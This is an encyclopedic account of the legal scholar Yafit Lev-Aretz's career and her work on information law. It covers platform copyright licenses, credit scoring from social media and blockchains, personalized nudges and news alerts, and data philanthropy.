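# Yafit Lev-Aretz: career and scholarship in information law

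## Education, academic posts and early work on copyright

Yafit Lev-Aretz is a legal scholar who studies information law, the rules on who may collect, copy, use and share information. She is an associate professor of law at the Zicklin School of Business at Baruch College, City University of New York. She also directs the Tech Ethics program at the Zicklin Center for Corporate Integrity and is an adjunct professor at the NYU School of Law. Her published work begins in 2012 with copyright in user-uploaded video. She then wrote about lending decisions that draw on social media and about the design of personalized choices, and later argued at length against consent as the basis of privacy law.

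According to NYU, Lev-Aretz has an LL.B. from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, an LL.M. from Columbia Law School and an S.J.D., the research doctorate in law, from the University of Pennsylvania. While working on her doctorate, she was also an intellectual property fellow at Columbia's Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts, according to a 2014 author note. She then became a postdoctoral fellow at NYU's Information Law Institute, and in fall 2018 she joined Baruch College as an assistant professor. A University of Haifa biography from her time as an assistant professor also lists a research fellowship at the Tow Center at Columbia Journalism School. Baruch lists a 2020 teaching award from its Zicklin School. She seems to have been promoted to associate professor in 2024, since her author note in a Cardozo law journal that February lists her as an assistant professor and one in the *Columbia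 Science and Technology Law Review* that fall lists her as an associate professor.

Lev-Aretz has also worked with the kind of company she writes about. According to her NYU biography, she has held director and adviser roles at several private companies, and her Baruch biography lists her as chair of a joint academia-industry research group with Facebook.

Much of the vocabulary of her later work comes from privacy law. Under notice and consent, a company discloses its data practices and the user's agreement makes them permissible. This leaves people to protect their own data by reading policies, opting out and so on, which is called privacy self-management. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, contextual integrity, under which a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a family doctor may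 properly send a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose. A nudge changes the arrangement while leaving every option open.

Private ordering is a key term in Lev-Aretz's work from the first article onward. It means rules that companies and other private parties, rather than a legislature, make through contracts, policies and technology.

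### Licenses between platforms and copyright owners

In *Second Level Agreements*, Lev-Aretz (2012) addressed the puzzle of why user-upload sites flourished even though they were full of infringing material and their owners were easy to sue. One example was a Minnesota couple's video of their wedding party dancing down the aisle to Chris Brown's "Forever". It was probably posted to YouTube without a license for the song, but it was still there eighteen months later and had drawn 61 million viewers.

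Under American copyright law, the owner of such a song had two obvious responses. The owner could sue the platform for its users' infringement (secondary liability) or send it a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The DMCA shields platforms from such suits if they meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material when the owner complains. The legal scholar Tim Wu had already described a third possibility, "tolerated use", in which the owner knows about the copying and does nothing to stop it.

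Lev-Aretz thought so much music stayed online because copyright owners were licensing platforms in advance for whatever their users would do with the works, and not just because owners tolerated its use. In return, the owners got royalties, a stake in the company or a share of the advertising revenue. She called these licenses Second Level Agreements because they were between the owner and the platform, rather than between the owner and the user as in an ordinary license. Other legal writers took up the term within two years.

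YouTube was the main case study. It signed the first such deal with Warner Music Group in September 2006, and by May 2007 it had deals with all four major record companies. The early deals took months of separate negotiation, but Content ID, YouTube's matching system, then made them routine. An owner supplies reference copies of its works and chooses whether YouTube should block matching videos, track their viewing figures, or run advertisements against them and pay the owner a share. The software compares each upload with the references and applies the owner's choice to any match. More than a thousand owners had joined by late 2009, and the great majority chose a share of the advertising money over removal.

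The person who made the video depends on a license without being a party to it, and usually without knowing its terms, which reached the public only through press releases and news reports. YouTube's own terms of service still forbade users to upload copyrighted material without permission. Lev-Aretz thought that a user who was sued could probably still win. One defense would be an implied license, since the owner knew of such uses and encouraged them. Another would be estoppel, which stops an owner from suing over conduct that the owner led the other side to believe was acceptable. But she thought such a lawsuit highly unlikely, so she put more weight on the deals' practical effects.

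Users had no control over the arrangement. Talks to renew the Warner license broke down in 2008, and Warner's whole catalog left YouTube for nine months, along with many users' own videos. Small owners and small platforms mostly got no deal at all because they had too little to offer each other. Matching software also cannot determine whether a use is fair under the fair use doctrine, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and comment. In April 2010 the company that owned the film *Downfall* had a popular series of parodies removed from YouTube, which caused an outcry. Lev-Aretz pointed out that people could object only because they had already seen the parodies. If the company had registered the film with Content ID beforehand and chosen to block matches, probably none of them would have appeared. An automatic block also involves no takedown notice, so the user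 loses the chance to make the formal reply that the DMCA provides for.

Her broadest objection was that these contracts were undemocratic because, unlike ordinary contracts, they governed millions of people who were not parties to them. She compared the companies to "private legislatures" with no duty to consider the public.

Still, she judged that the agreements did more good than harm, because most of this material would have been taken down without them, and she proposed only modest changes. She thought that requiring companies to publish the contracts in full would be unreasonable to those with trade secrets. She preferred to require a public statement of what users may do and what happens to their work when a deal expires, and to let the Copyright Office fine companies that fail to provide one. Platforms that filter would also have to let users contest removals, as YouTube already did.

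The article's complaint about secrecy has held up well. Xiyin Tang's *Privatizing Copyright* (2023) reports that Facebook and YouTube rarely rely on the DMCA and that confidential licenses with large owners govern what users may create. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, calls agreements of this kind "DMCA-plus" and stresses that they make platforms gatekeepers again, this time through software. Lev-Aretz's forecast has been less accurate. She expected cheap direct licenses for amateurs, such as a $1.99 song license that had just come on the market, to undermine the platform deals over time. By Tang's account, the platform deals still dominated a decade later.

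### From Congress to private deals

Lev-Aretz (2013), in *Copyright Lawmaking and Public Choice*, explained why industries with strong lobbies would write their rules by contract by pointing to the failure of two bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the Protect IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. According to Hart, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *The Politics of File Sharing in the United States*, both bills targeted companies outside the United States that illegally hosted copyrighted content. American courts could not reach those companies, so the bills would have required American intermediaries to block the sites or cut off their income.

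The argument starts from public choice theory, which treats lawmaking as a contest that the strongest organized interest group wins. In this model, a legislature passes too few laws that benefit everybody and too many that hand resources to one group (economists call the pursuit of such laws rent-seeking). Copyright scholars had long used the model to explain why record labels and film studios did so well in Congress. A few companies with a lot at stake can organize more easily than millions of users who each have a little at stake.

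On January 18, 2012, websites went dark for 24 hours in protest against the bills, and Congress then shelved both indefinitely. This outcome does not fit the model well, because a large and scattered public seemed to have beaten a concentrated industry. Lev-Aretz's explanation was that the technology industry had become very influential in copyright politics, and that social networks had made it easier to mobilize individual users, who normally stay out of the contest because of that difficulty.

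She did not conclude that the model no longer applied. Even with a second industry involved, the fight was still between organized groups, and she thought the public's part in it depended on unusual circumstances. She described the public as a "sleeping giant" that might wake again. One protest is weak evidence either way. Her next article mentions that the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2012 after mass protests across Europe. That makes the American episode look somewhat less unusual, although both could easily have been part of a single wave.

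Legislation is slow and uncertain when an industry faces a strong opponent in Washington and the public might get involved. A contract with the opponent is quicker. Lev-Aretz therefore expected the entertainment and technology industries to make more rules by partnership, and she thought such rules could be as effective as statutes. Deals across industries, such as one between a film studio and a broadband provider, were the least studied form of private ordering. Scholars had focused on the terms that companies impose on users, such as license agreements and digital locks, and on pooling within one industry, as when music publishers license through a collecting society.

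In *Combating Trademark Infringement Online*, a short symposium piece, Lev-Aretz (2014) found the same pattern in trademark enforcement. Trademark law had no statutory counterpart to the DMCA. Courts had held that a site was not liable merely because it knew in general that counterfeits were sold there, but the limits of liability remained unclear to both brand owners and platforms. Private schemes were filling the gap. In one, brand owners reported sellers of counterfeits directly to credit card and payment companies. By February 2014 they had referred over 8,400 websites, and the payment companies had closed more than 2,800 merchant accounts. Advertising networks had agreed to drop infringing sites, and a group that included Google, Visa and PayPal shared information about illegal online pharmacies.

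Those numbers come from the schemes themselves, and a count of closed accounts does not show how many sellers opened new ones. The claim that the schemes grew out of the failed bills is better supported. At a hearing, Congressman Howard Coble credited the SOPA debate with making some parties more willing to promote voluntary best practices.

Lev-Aretz acknowledged that the schemes were cheaper than lawsuits, easy to amend and able to work across borders. But she worried that they bypassed the legislative process, creating rules with the reach of a statute but none of its transparency or accountability. Some were not public, including agreements with the Chinese sites Taobao and Alibaba. White House officials had encouraged others, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw as an implied threat of regulation. Courts also consider industry practice when they decide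 trademark cases, so a private deal among large companies could become the legal standard for small ones that never joined it.

Goodyear (2025) finds that the DMCA has strongly influenced the trademark takedown procedures that platforms adopted on their own, that these procedures still vary considerably, and that platforms in the same sector tend to copy one another. Goodyear too expects such private practice to shape future court-made law. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a copyright case on secondary liability. In *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026) warn that the decision could upend established principles for trademarks as well. Lev-Aretz had argued that intermediaries join these partnerships partly to escape the fear of litigation, a motive that would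 weaken if *Cox* does reduce their exposure.

### Fair use as a prompt to license

A user who wants a work that the big private deals don't cover has to find the owner and negotiate, sometimes with several owners for a single work, and may still be refused. The owners of "orphan works" cannot be found at all. In *The Subtle Incentive Theory of Copyright Licensing*, Lev-Aretz (2015) argued that this shortage of licenses pushes people toward piracy or makes them give up, and that either result defeats the purpose for which the Constitution allows copyright.

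Other scholars had proposed compulsory licenses, which take away the owner's right to refuse, or had trusted the market to produce collective licensing by itself. Lev-Aretz looked for a middle course in fair use. Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the work. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in the mid-1990s, a federal appeals court counted lost license fees as market harm where the licensing market was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Critics called this circular, because the owner has lost a fee only if the user needed a license, which is what the court has to decide. Courts nevertheless continued to treat the availability of a license as a reason to reject fair use.

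She proposed applying the test in both directions. If the owner offers an accessible and efficient license, the fourth factor favors the owner. If the user tried in good faith to get such a license but none existed, the factor favors the user. Owners can still refuse to license, but refusing weakens any later lawsuit. The change needs no new statute, which mattered because she thought Congress was unlikely to reform copyright. Two district courts had recently moved in this direction in cases about copying by nonprofit educational institutions.

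It is doubtful that this would put much pressure on owners, because it matters only when an owner expects to argue fair use in court. Lev-Aretz herself observed in 2012 that disputes over amateur uploads hardly ever get that far, because owners sue the platform rather than the uploader. The theory looks stronger for libraries, universities and commercial users, since owners have more reason to sue them.

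The 2015 article was the last of the four on copyright and trademark, but she remained concerned with private rules in her later work. A few years later the Tow Center described her field as "self-regulatory regimes set by private entities and the legal vacuum they create". YouTube users in 2012, who were subject to terms that other parties had settled and would not disclose, were in much the same position as the people in her later work whose data companies collect and score. She first extended this concern to consumer lending, in articles with Nizan Geslevich Packin. Packin, whom she had thanked for comments on *Second Level Agreements*, is now a professor in the same department at Baruch.

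## Credit scores built from social media and blockchain records

An American who has never borrowed usually has no credit score, and lenders are reluctant to lend to people without one. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, estimated that about 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19.4 million had records that could not be scored. Many of them are young, elderly, poor or new to the country, and some end up with payday loans on very bad terms. Online lenders saw these people as potential customers and looked for other data that might predict repayment. One credit card issuer had found that people who bought felt pads for their furniture were very likely to repay their debts.

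Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz (2016), in *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked*, studied lenders who used applicants' social media accounts and social ties for this purpose. They called the practice social credit. (The Chinese government programs of the same name are a different thing.)

Their main example was Lenddo, a Hong Kong startup. Applicants gave Lenddo access to their social media profiles, and its software produced a score that determined whether they got a loan and on what terms. At one point the software also checked messages for shared slang, as a sign of closeness between friends. If a borrower defaulted, Lenddo could alert the borrower's friends and lower their scores too. Facebook patented a blunter method, though the patent does not show that anyone used it. Under this method, a lender averages the credit ratings of an applicant's connections and rejects the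 application if the average is too low.

The two authors expected social credit to spread from startups to mainstream lenders. There were already signs that it might not, some in their own footnotes. Lenddo had stopped lending by early 2015 and was selling its scoring software instead. In February 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lenders were dropping plans to judge people by social media. One of them, LendUp, said it had tested such data but did not use it in lending decisions, because the law was unclear. But *Who's Keeping Score?* (Hiller and Jones, 2022) lists social media activity among the data that newer credit products use, along with college grades and the time of day a person applies.

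### Four kinds of borrower

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz predicted four responses from consumers. Type A people understand the system but value privacy or something else more than a cheaper loan. They stay off social networks or refuse to tidy up their profiles. Lenders then have to do more work to assess them, and they pass on the cost. This penalty would grow as people with good data reveal it, making it more expensive for everyone else to hold back, a process economists call unraveling. Eventually only the wealthy could afford to be Type A.

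Type B people want the cheaper loan, so they drop any friend who might hurt their score and avoid making new friends like that. Type C people behave like Type A, but out of laziness or because they don't understand what is at stake. Type D people expect a bad score and stay offline to hide the evidence. This backfires because lenders assume the worst about anyone who seems to be hiding something.

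The authors derived these types from economic theory, not from data on borrowers. Their evidence for Type B comes from other markets. For example, in a 2014 survey by the recruiting company Jobvite, 40 percent of job seekers said they had modified their social media presence. This is only modest support, because hiding a photo is a much smaller sacrifice than dropping a friend. Types A and C would be hard to tell apart in practice, because they differ only in their reasons.

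### Harm to applicants and to their friends

The authors saw little wrong with applicants knowingly giving lenders personal information in return for a better interest rate. More than 2.5 million drivers had made a similar trade with the insurer Progressive, which records how they drive and sets their premiums accordingly. The authors thought freedom of contract could justify such exchanges. Lev-Aretz's later work, by contrast, rejects consent as the basis of privacy law.

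They were much more worried about the applicant's friends, who have not consented. A lender with the applicant's password can read posts that friends meant for a small circle. Even a lender that looks only at public posts might keep the data and use it when one of those friends applies for a loan. Software can also infer things that people never posted. In one study the authors cite, researchers used Facebook "likes" to predict traits such as sexual orientation and political views with 80 to 90 percent accuracy. The authors called this "derivative" harm, as opposed to direct harm to the applicant. They explained it using contextual integrity, because people shared the information to socialize and lenders used it in a setting nobody expected.

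They admitted that the argument has a weakness. If social credit became common, people would come to expect it, and an objection based on those expectations would lose most of its force just when the practice affected the most people.

Their argument about segregation does not depend on expectations. If enough people behave like Type B, social networks will become divided by wealth. Users would unfriend people who went bankrupt or lost their jobs, and an executive might avoid following a charity for poor families. People who grew up in a poor neighborhood would have to choose between old friends and a good score. The authors compared this with the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have old data about themselves deleted, and said that social credit would turn it into something like a duty. Useful information often comes from acquaintances in other walks of life, so losing them makes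 it harder to move up.

It is unclear how much of this would happen. Yanhao Wei and colleagues, whose economic model the authors cite, also expected people to form more of their friendships with others of similar wealth, but could not say how large the effect would be or whether it would outweigh the benefits of better access to credit.

### Why not disclosure or discrimination law?

Citron and Pasquale had already criticized ordinary credit scores in *The Scored Society* (2014). They argued that scoring companies keep their methods secret, that the results are often arbitrary, and that programmers build their own biases into the software. They wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems and individuals to have a real chance to challenge their scores.

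Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz thought social data would make these problems worse. A lender can leave race out of its model, but a learning algorithm may reconstruct it from other variables, such as zip code. Many people also do much of their socializing offline, so their social media accounts represent them poorly.

One possible remedy is to make lenders disclose what data they use and how, but the authors doubted that this would help much. Long disclosure documents have not led people to make better choices about mortgages or credit cards, and lenders that use machine learning may not fully understand what they are disclosing. Scoring formulas are also trade secrets.

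Another is the disparate impact doctrine, under which a practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended that. The authors pointed out that traditional scores still disadvantage minorities despite decades of credit discrimination law. To prove that an algorithm is biased, a plaintiff might need its source code and the programmers' logs, which the company will not want to hand over. The doctrine also fits part of the problem badly, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects people on grounds such as race, sex, age and receipt of public assistance, but not on the ground that their friends are poor.

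### The right to be unnetworked

The authors therefore proposed a general ban: lenders may not obtain or use social information to assess a person's creditworthiness. They defined social information broadly, as data in any form about a person's past, present or future social ties, online or offline. A lender that receives such data without asking has not broken the rule, but it may use the data only under one of five exceptions:

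- The lender may consider a financial guarantee that someone gives because of a personal tie to the borrower.
- It may use social information where federal, state or local law requires this.
- It may use it to decide who qualifies for a special credit program for people without scores. The program needs a written plan that says whom it is meant to benefit and how it will decide.
- It may use it as far as necessary to prevent or detect fraud, and may have to demonstrate the need.
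- It may use it if the consumer makes a formal, detailed request, which the lender must document. The information may then help the consumer but may not count against them.

A stricter rule covers data about the social ties of the applicant's contacts. Even under an exception, a lender may never analyze, use or store this data separately from the applicant's own social information.

Dana, an invented applicant, is 24, arrived in the United States last year and has no credit file. Dana asks a lender to consider five years of running a volunteer group, as shown by a LinkedIn profile and its connections. The fifth exception applies once Dana formally makes the request and the lender records it. If the profile is impressive, the lender may approve a loan it would normally refuse. If two of Dana's friends have defaulted on loans, the lender must ignore this and apply its usual criteria. It may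 well then refuse Dana, who has no file, but Dana is no worse off for having asked. The lender also must not open files on the two friends.

The example shows two gaps in the proposal. The first is that the friends' data still reach a lender without their agreement, since the stricter rule only stops the lender from using the data separately. The authors had called this the most troubling privacy problem, which their proposal reduces but does not remove. The second gap is unraveling. The authors said the fifth exception would not hurt people who make no request, because lenders may not draw conclusions from their silence. But if the applicants with the best profiles all ask and get approved, the remaining applicants will be riskier on average, and a lender could raise prices for all of them without drawing a conclusion about any one person.

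Lenders would object that social data make scores more accurate and let them approve people whom the standard scores leave out. The authors accepted much of this but replied that society sometimes forbids a financially sensible practice because of its other effects. Knowing that an applicant is terminally ill would help a lender, yet federal law mostly bars lenders from using medical information. They modeled their proposal on this ban. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 similarly restricts health insurers and employers. The authors also noted that airlines mostly don't charge by body weight and that a Mississippi bill to bar restaurants from serving obese customers failed.

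The medical and genetic laws are good precedents because in both cases lawmakers deliberately excluded predictive data. The Mississippi bill seems irrelevant. Someone could object to the comparison because people choose their friends, unlike their genes. The authors see that as a reason for the ban, because a score that depends on friends puts pressure on whom people choose.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Wei and colleagues found that network data could make credit scores either more or less accurate. The article also gives inconsistent figures for the number of people who might gain, citing both the CFPB's total of about 45 million and a total of nearly 67 million from a survey of households that make little or no use of banks. The second figure measures something different, since lacking a bank account is not the same as lacking a credit score. If social data help many of these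 people, the third and fifth exceptions would preserve some of the gain.

### Scores on the blockchain

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz also wrote *Big Data and Social Netbanks* and handbook chapters on algorithms and discrimination (2018) and social profiling (2020). In 2024 they published two articles on credit scores in decentralized finance (DeFi), a set of financial services that run on blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that no single company controls. *Crypto-Native Credit Score* (Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz, 2024) explains why demand for credit scores arose in DeFi.

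A DeFi loan runs on a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. Lenders deposit cryptocurrency in a pool, and borrowers take some of it out by pledging other cryptocurrency as collateral. The program identifies a borrower only by the address of a digital wallet, so a borrower could otherwise keep the money without repaying it. To protect the lenders, the program requires collateral worth more than the loan and sells the collateral if its value falls too far. Such loans are not much use to people who need credit because they have no money, although DeFi's supporters had promised to open up finance to them.

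Some services began to score borrowers so that they could lend with less collateral. One kind of score uses "off-chain" data, meaning data from outside the blockchain, often combined with blockchain records. The other, the crypto-native score, relies only on a wallet's blockchain activity. Spectral, for example, fed a wallet's age, past transactions and forced sales of collateral into machine learning models to produce an equivalent of a FICO score. Other services based scores on trading, voting on how a service is run, or digital collectibles.

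*Decentralized Credit Scoring* (Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz, 2024) examines the first kind. These scores use outside data ranging from ordinary credit reports to social media information, so they can inherit the errors and biases in that data. The blockchain adds two more sources of error. First, a smart contract cannot directly access data outside the blockchain, so it depends on programs called oracles to supply information such as today's price of a currency. If the oracle is wrong, the contract acts on the error automatically. Second, upgrades to the contract's code can introduce new mistakes. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz called the result "black box 3.0" and wanted regulators to strengthen the points where DeFi connects to traditional finance.

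Crypto-native scores avoid the outside data, but Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz note that they leave out people with little blockchain history, much as other credit scores leave out people with thin credit files. Defaulters can also open a new wallet and start again, so a clean record is less informative. Some scoring involves a conflict of interest. One service, Telefy, promised higher scores to users who held its own coin.

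Their most original objection is to how people build a score. Newcomers have no record, so they cannot get a loan with reduced collateral. To build a record, they have to take out loans with excess collateral and repay them, as many services recommend.

Suppose a borrower has $1,500 and doesn't need a loan, but takes one to build a credit score. The borrower buys $1,500 of cryptocurrency, pledges it as collateral and borrows $1,000 in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The contract sells the collateral if its value falls to $1,200. The price drops by 20 percent, so the contract sells, takes back the $1,000, charges a $60 fee and returns $140. With the $1,000 from the loan, the borrower now has $1,140. That is a loss of $360 before interest, of which $300 comes from the fall in price and $60 from the fee. The forced sale also goes on the wallet's record and may lower the borrower's score.

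The authors argued that this could amount to predatory lending, meaning loans that do serious net harm to borrowers, often vulnerable ones. They stressed that promoters had marketed cryptocurrency heavily to minority communities with good reason to distrust banks. The incentive they describe is real, and the harm follows if prices fall, but it is less clear how many people have been harmed. Most of the actual losses in their account come from the collapse of FTX, Celsius and similar centralized firms, which held customers' money and were not scoring services.

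### Who could regulate it

US lending law mostly applies to a "person" who lends or reports on borrowers, and lending software may not count as one. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz reviewed the main statutes for this problem. They doubted that the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of a loan, covers decentralized finance (DeFi) services. They were also unsure whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers services that exist entirely on a blockchain.

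The Fair Credit Reporting Act looked more promising. It lets people see their credit reports and dispute errors, and the authors thought it probably covers companies that sell blockchain scores to others. It may not cover a service that scores borrowers only for its own use, and it is unclear whether a report on a wallet counts as a report on an individual.

The authors worried that none of the several agencies with some authority over cryptocurrency would take responsibility for it, and they wanted the CFPB to take the lead. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the bureau make rules against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by any person who offers a consumer financial product. The act's definition of "person" ends with the words "other entity", so it is more likely to cover a DeFi service than the narrower definitions elsewhere. They also wanted the bureau to regulate "finfluencers", people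 who promote investments on social media. Finfluencers would have to tell regulators what they were paid and what they owned before promoting anything, and money from illegal promotions would go into a fund for consumers who lost money.

Finding someone to enforce a rule against may be easier than it sounds, because identifiable people run many supposedly decentralized services. In a case against Ooki DAO, a collective that governed a trading service, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission argued that members who voted on how it was run could be personally liable. The plan's heavy reliance on one agency, the CFPB, is a bigger risk. The signs of CFPB interest cited in the paper all date from 2021 and 2022, and the bureau had not yet said anything specific about blockchain credit scores when the paper was written.

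## Personalized choices, data philanthropy and the effect of privacy rules on innovation

The data a lender uses to score a borrower can also help a company decide how to present a choice to that person. Lev-Aretz called this personalized choice architecture, and it became one of her main subjects in the late 2010s. In the same years she wrote about news alerts, companies that share their data for public benefit, and the claim that privacy rules hold back innovation.

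### Nudges fitted to one person

A supermarket that puts fruit at eye level nudges every shopper the same way. It relies on a habit most people share, and anyone can see what the shop has done. An online shop can fit the nudge to each customer. If its records show that one customer buys on impulse late at night and another hurries when stock is low, it can send the first an offer at 11 p.m. and show the second a warning that only two items are left. Both can still refuse, so these count as nudges. But each customer sees only one version and may never find out that the shop chose it for them.

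In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung called this kind of practice "hypernudging". By Yeung's account, it differs from an ordinary nudge, such as the fixed placement of a cafeteria's salad bar, because the software keeps monitoring people and adjusting what they see. The adjustments respond to what each person does and to patterns across all users. The software also sends new data back to the company, which can reuse them for other purposes. Yeung doubted that notice and consent could make hypernudging legitimate.

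Lev-Aretz wrote about personalized choices in "Facebook and the perils of a personalized choice architecture", an opinion article that the technology site TechCrunch published on April 24, 2018, about a month after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. The site had published her article "Free choice must be free" in June 2017. Baruch College also lists a 2017 TechCrunch piece with a longer title, a joke that anything talking and acting like a government must be a tech giant. The two pieces are probably the same article, since Baruch's description of the latter calls it "Free choice must be free" and NYU links to only one article from that year. The longer title recalls her 2012 comparison of platforms and copyright owners to private legislatures.

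She gave talks called "Personalized Choice Architecture" in Haifa in 2018, at Baruch in 2019 and at a Cornell Tech workshop on digital manipulation in 2020, and later gave talks called "Humanized Choice Architecture". These talks are known mainly by title, and she does not seem to have published a full article on either theme. The same is largely true of her talks and interviews on AI ethics, which include a 2018 podcast with Gal Yona on fairness in machine learning and a 2020 talk at Wharton on social credit and AI ethics. She and Geslevich Packin also ran a session at Baruch on the legal and ethical problems of ChatGPT. Her work on news alerts shows more fully what worried her about personalization.

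### News alerts

Lev-Aretz did this work with Madelyn Sanfilippo, who studies how institutions govern technology. They studied push notifications, the short alerts that news apps send to a phone. CITP's *Do Mobile News Alerts Undermine Media’s Role in Democracy?* is an account of a talk Sanfilippo gave about the project at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. According to that account, 85 percent of Americans got news on mobile devices in 2017, and news apps tend to have alerts switched on by default. That default is a form of choice architecture. Many people read the alert and never open the story, so its wording may be all they learn about an event.

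Their first paper, "Breaking News", appeared in the online journal *First Monday* in 2017. According to the Tow Center's *Pushing News Agendas*, it placed the subject within legal and media scholarship, then compared reporting on the 1973 firing of special prosecutor Archibald Cox, ordered by President Nixon, with reporting on President Trump's 2017 firing of FBI director James Comey. The events are similar, but only the second happened in the age of phone alerts. This comparison can't isolate the effect of alerts, however, because cable television and the web also changed the news in the 44 years between the firings.

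The second paper, *Topic polarization and push notifications* (2019), was more systematic. Lev-Aretz and Sanfilippo took alerts about disasters, gun violence and terrorism from the archive of an app called Breaking News, and used sentiment analysis software to rate how emotional or opinionated the wording was. Partisan news organizations emphasized different stories and put the same event in different categories. For example, one outlet might call an event a terrorist attack while another called it a mass shooting. The outlets also exaggerated different types of stories, and their wording was more subjective on some topics than on others.

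These results describe what the outlets sent, not what readers came to believe. Sentiment software is also imprecise for this material, because even an accurate alert about a massacre will contain emotional words.

In the talk, Sanfilippo reported signs of more individual tailoring. Some publishers adjusted messages to what they took to be a person's reading level, and some used personal information that the reader had never given them. At many publishers, the business side, not the editors, decided how personalization would work. This tailoring comes closest to what Yeung described, although the blog post gives no figures for how often it happened.

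Their most detailed example is about news alerts targeted by location. The morning after Florida's August 2018 primaries for governor, NBC News told users in Miami that Ron DeSantis had won the Republican nomination and would face the Democrat Andrew Gillum. Twenty-four minutes later, it told users in Orlando and Tallahassee that Gillum had won the Democratic primary. A national alert that afternoon named both candidates and mentioned their backers, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. NBC sorted users by location regardless of their politics or reading history, so the alerts were more personalized than a supermarket shelf but less so than a hypernudge.

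Lev-Aretz and Sanfilippo used the example in Nieman Lab's *News coverage gets geo-fragmented*, where they predicted that the 2020 election would begin an era of "gerrymandered news coverage". They wrote that some places had received alerts about only one party's candidate. That fits the alert for Orlando and Tallahassee, but the Miami alert named both men. They also thought such alerts could affect how well voters in a district know a candidate's name. This is plausible, but they gave no evidence about voters.

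They were fairly careful about the scale of the problem. They had found hundreds of location-based alerts about politics, but in only a few states, and these were a very small share of all alerts. (The Princeton blog post calls location-based personalization "common", which seems too strong for political news, though the post also mentions sports, where the practice was frequent.) They said some of this personalization was harmless and even useful, and that recent studies had cast doubt on the wider fear of filter bubbles, in which people see only news that suits their views. They still thought alerts might be a special case because so many readers see only the alerts.

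### Companies that give data away

An earthquake in Nepal in April 2015 killed nearly 9,000 people and displaced more than 2.8 million. Relief organizations did not know where the displaced people had gone. Ncell, the country's largest mobile network, worked with the nonprofit Flowminder to map their movements from the anonymized records of 12 million subscribers, and relief teams used the maps to decide where to send help.

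In *Data Philanthropy*, Lev-Aretz (2019) used this case to introduce a practice that legal scholars had almost ignored. She found only five law review articles that mentioned it, none in depth. She defined data philanthropy as a company sharing privately held data, or insights from the data, without payment and for the public good. She added that the new use should fall outside the company's normal business.

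Lev-Aretz disliked the term "data philanthropy" because philanthropy implies generosity, and companies often have other motives. A donor also needs to own the gift, and it isn't clear that a company owns its users' data. A company also still has the data after sharing them, so it gives up much less than a donor of money does. The main alternative was "data collaboratives", which she thought left out companies that simply publish a data set and included governments that share their own data. She kept "data philanthropy" for lack of a better term.

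In the most common arrangement, the company's own staff analyze the data and release only the results. Facebook has done this since 2017 with its Disaster Maps, which show aid organizations where people are and how they are moving during a crisis. This keeps the company in control of privacy and security, but it requires expertise that small companies often lack, and outside researchers can't contribute theirs. A company can also hand over the data set, give researchers remote access, go through a trusted third party, or let researchers send their algorithms to the data.

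The legal difficulty comes from the Fair Information Practice Principles, rules from the 1970s and early 1980s that underlie most privacy laws. One of them, purpose specification, requires a company to state why it is collecting personal data. Another, use limitation, forbids it to use the data for anything else later. When a phone company collects location records to run its network, it can't foresee that they will be useful after a particular earthquake, so it can't state that purpose.

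Lev-Aretz thought people exaggerated this obstacle in practice, because companies write their purposes so broadly that almost any sharing fits. Facebook's policy, for example, allowed it to give information to academics for research on "general social welfare". She suspected that many of those who asked for privacy guidance wanted the law to recognize data philanthropy and set standards for it. Although companies already avoid the rules, she argued that an exception would still be useful because it would give companies guidance on sharing responsibly and would bring in smaller ones that had never considered it.

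The exception would apply only where privacy protections prevent or limit a beneficial use. The review has three steps:

- The first is to classify the use. It may be an exigency, meaning an emergency with high risk and little time. It may be a response, which uses data to help solve a social problem. Or it may add to collective knowledge through research.
- The second is to weigh the harm that the use might do to people's privacy against the harm that would probably follow if nobody used the data.
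- The third is to set a limit on how long anyone may keep the reused data.

The Nepal maps would count as an exigency. The risk that movement records can identify people even without names would be weighed against the risk that injured people go without help. The time limit would run out when the emergency ended, and the relief organizations would then have to delete the data. In Europe, the exception would add least for research, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards.

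The Cambridge Analytica case is harder. In 2014 Facebook let an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, collect data from volunteers who had agreed to take part in a study. Kogan also obtained data about their friends, who had not agreed, and passed everything to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that used it to target voters. The scandal involved nearly 87 million users. Political targeting fits none of the three categories, so the exception would not have allowed it. But Kogan was already misusing the access Facebook had given him, and another rule would have helped only if somebody had enforced it. The study might well have passed the first step as research. The decision would then have depended on how much weight the reviewers gave the friends, who were in the same position as the friends of a Lenddo borrower.

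Many privacy scholars object to data philanthropy. They argue that companies should never have collected much of the data, and that calling its release charity makes the collection look respectable. Lev-Aretz took this objection seriously and compared the data to illegally obtained evidence, known in criminal procedure as the fruit of a poisonous tree. She replied that leaving the data unused does not undo the collection and only adds a lost benefit to the harm already done. She therefore argued that scholars should try to limit illegitimate collection and promote beneficial reuse at the same time, without letting one effort influence the other except in extreme cases.

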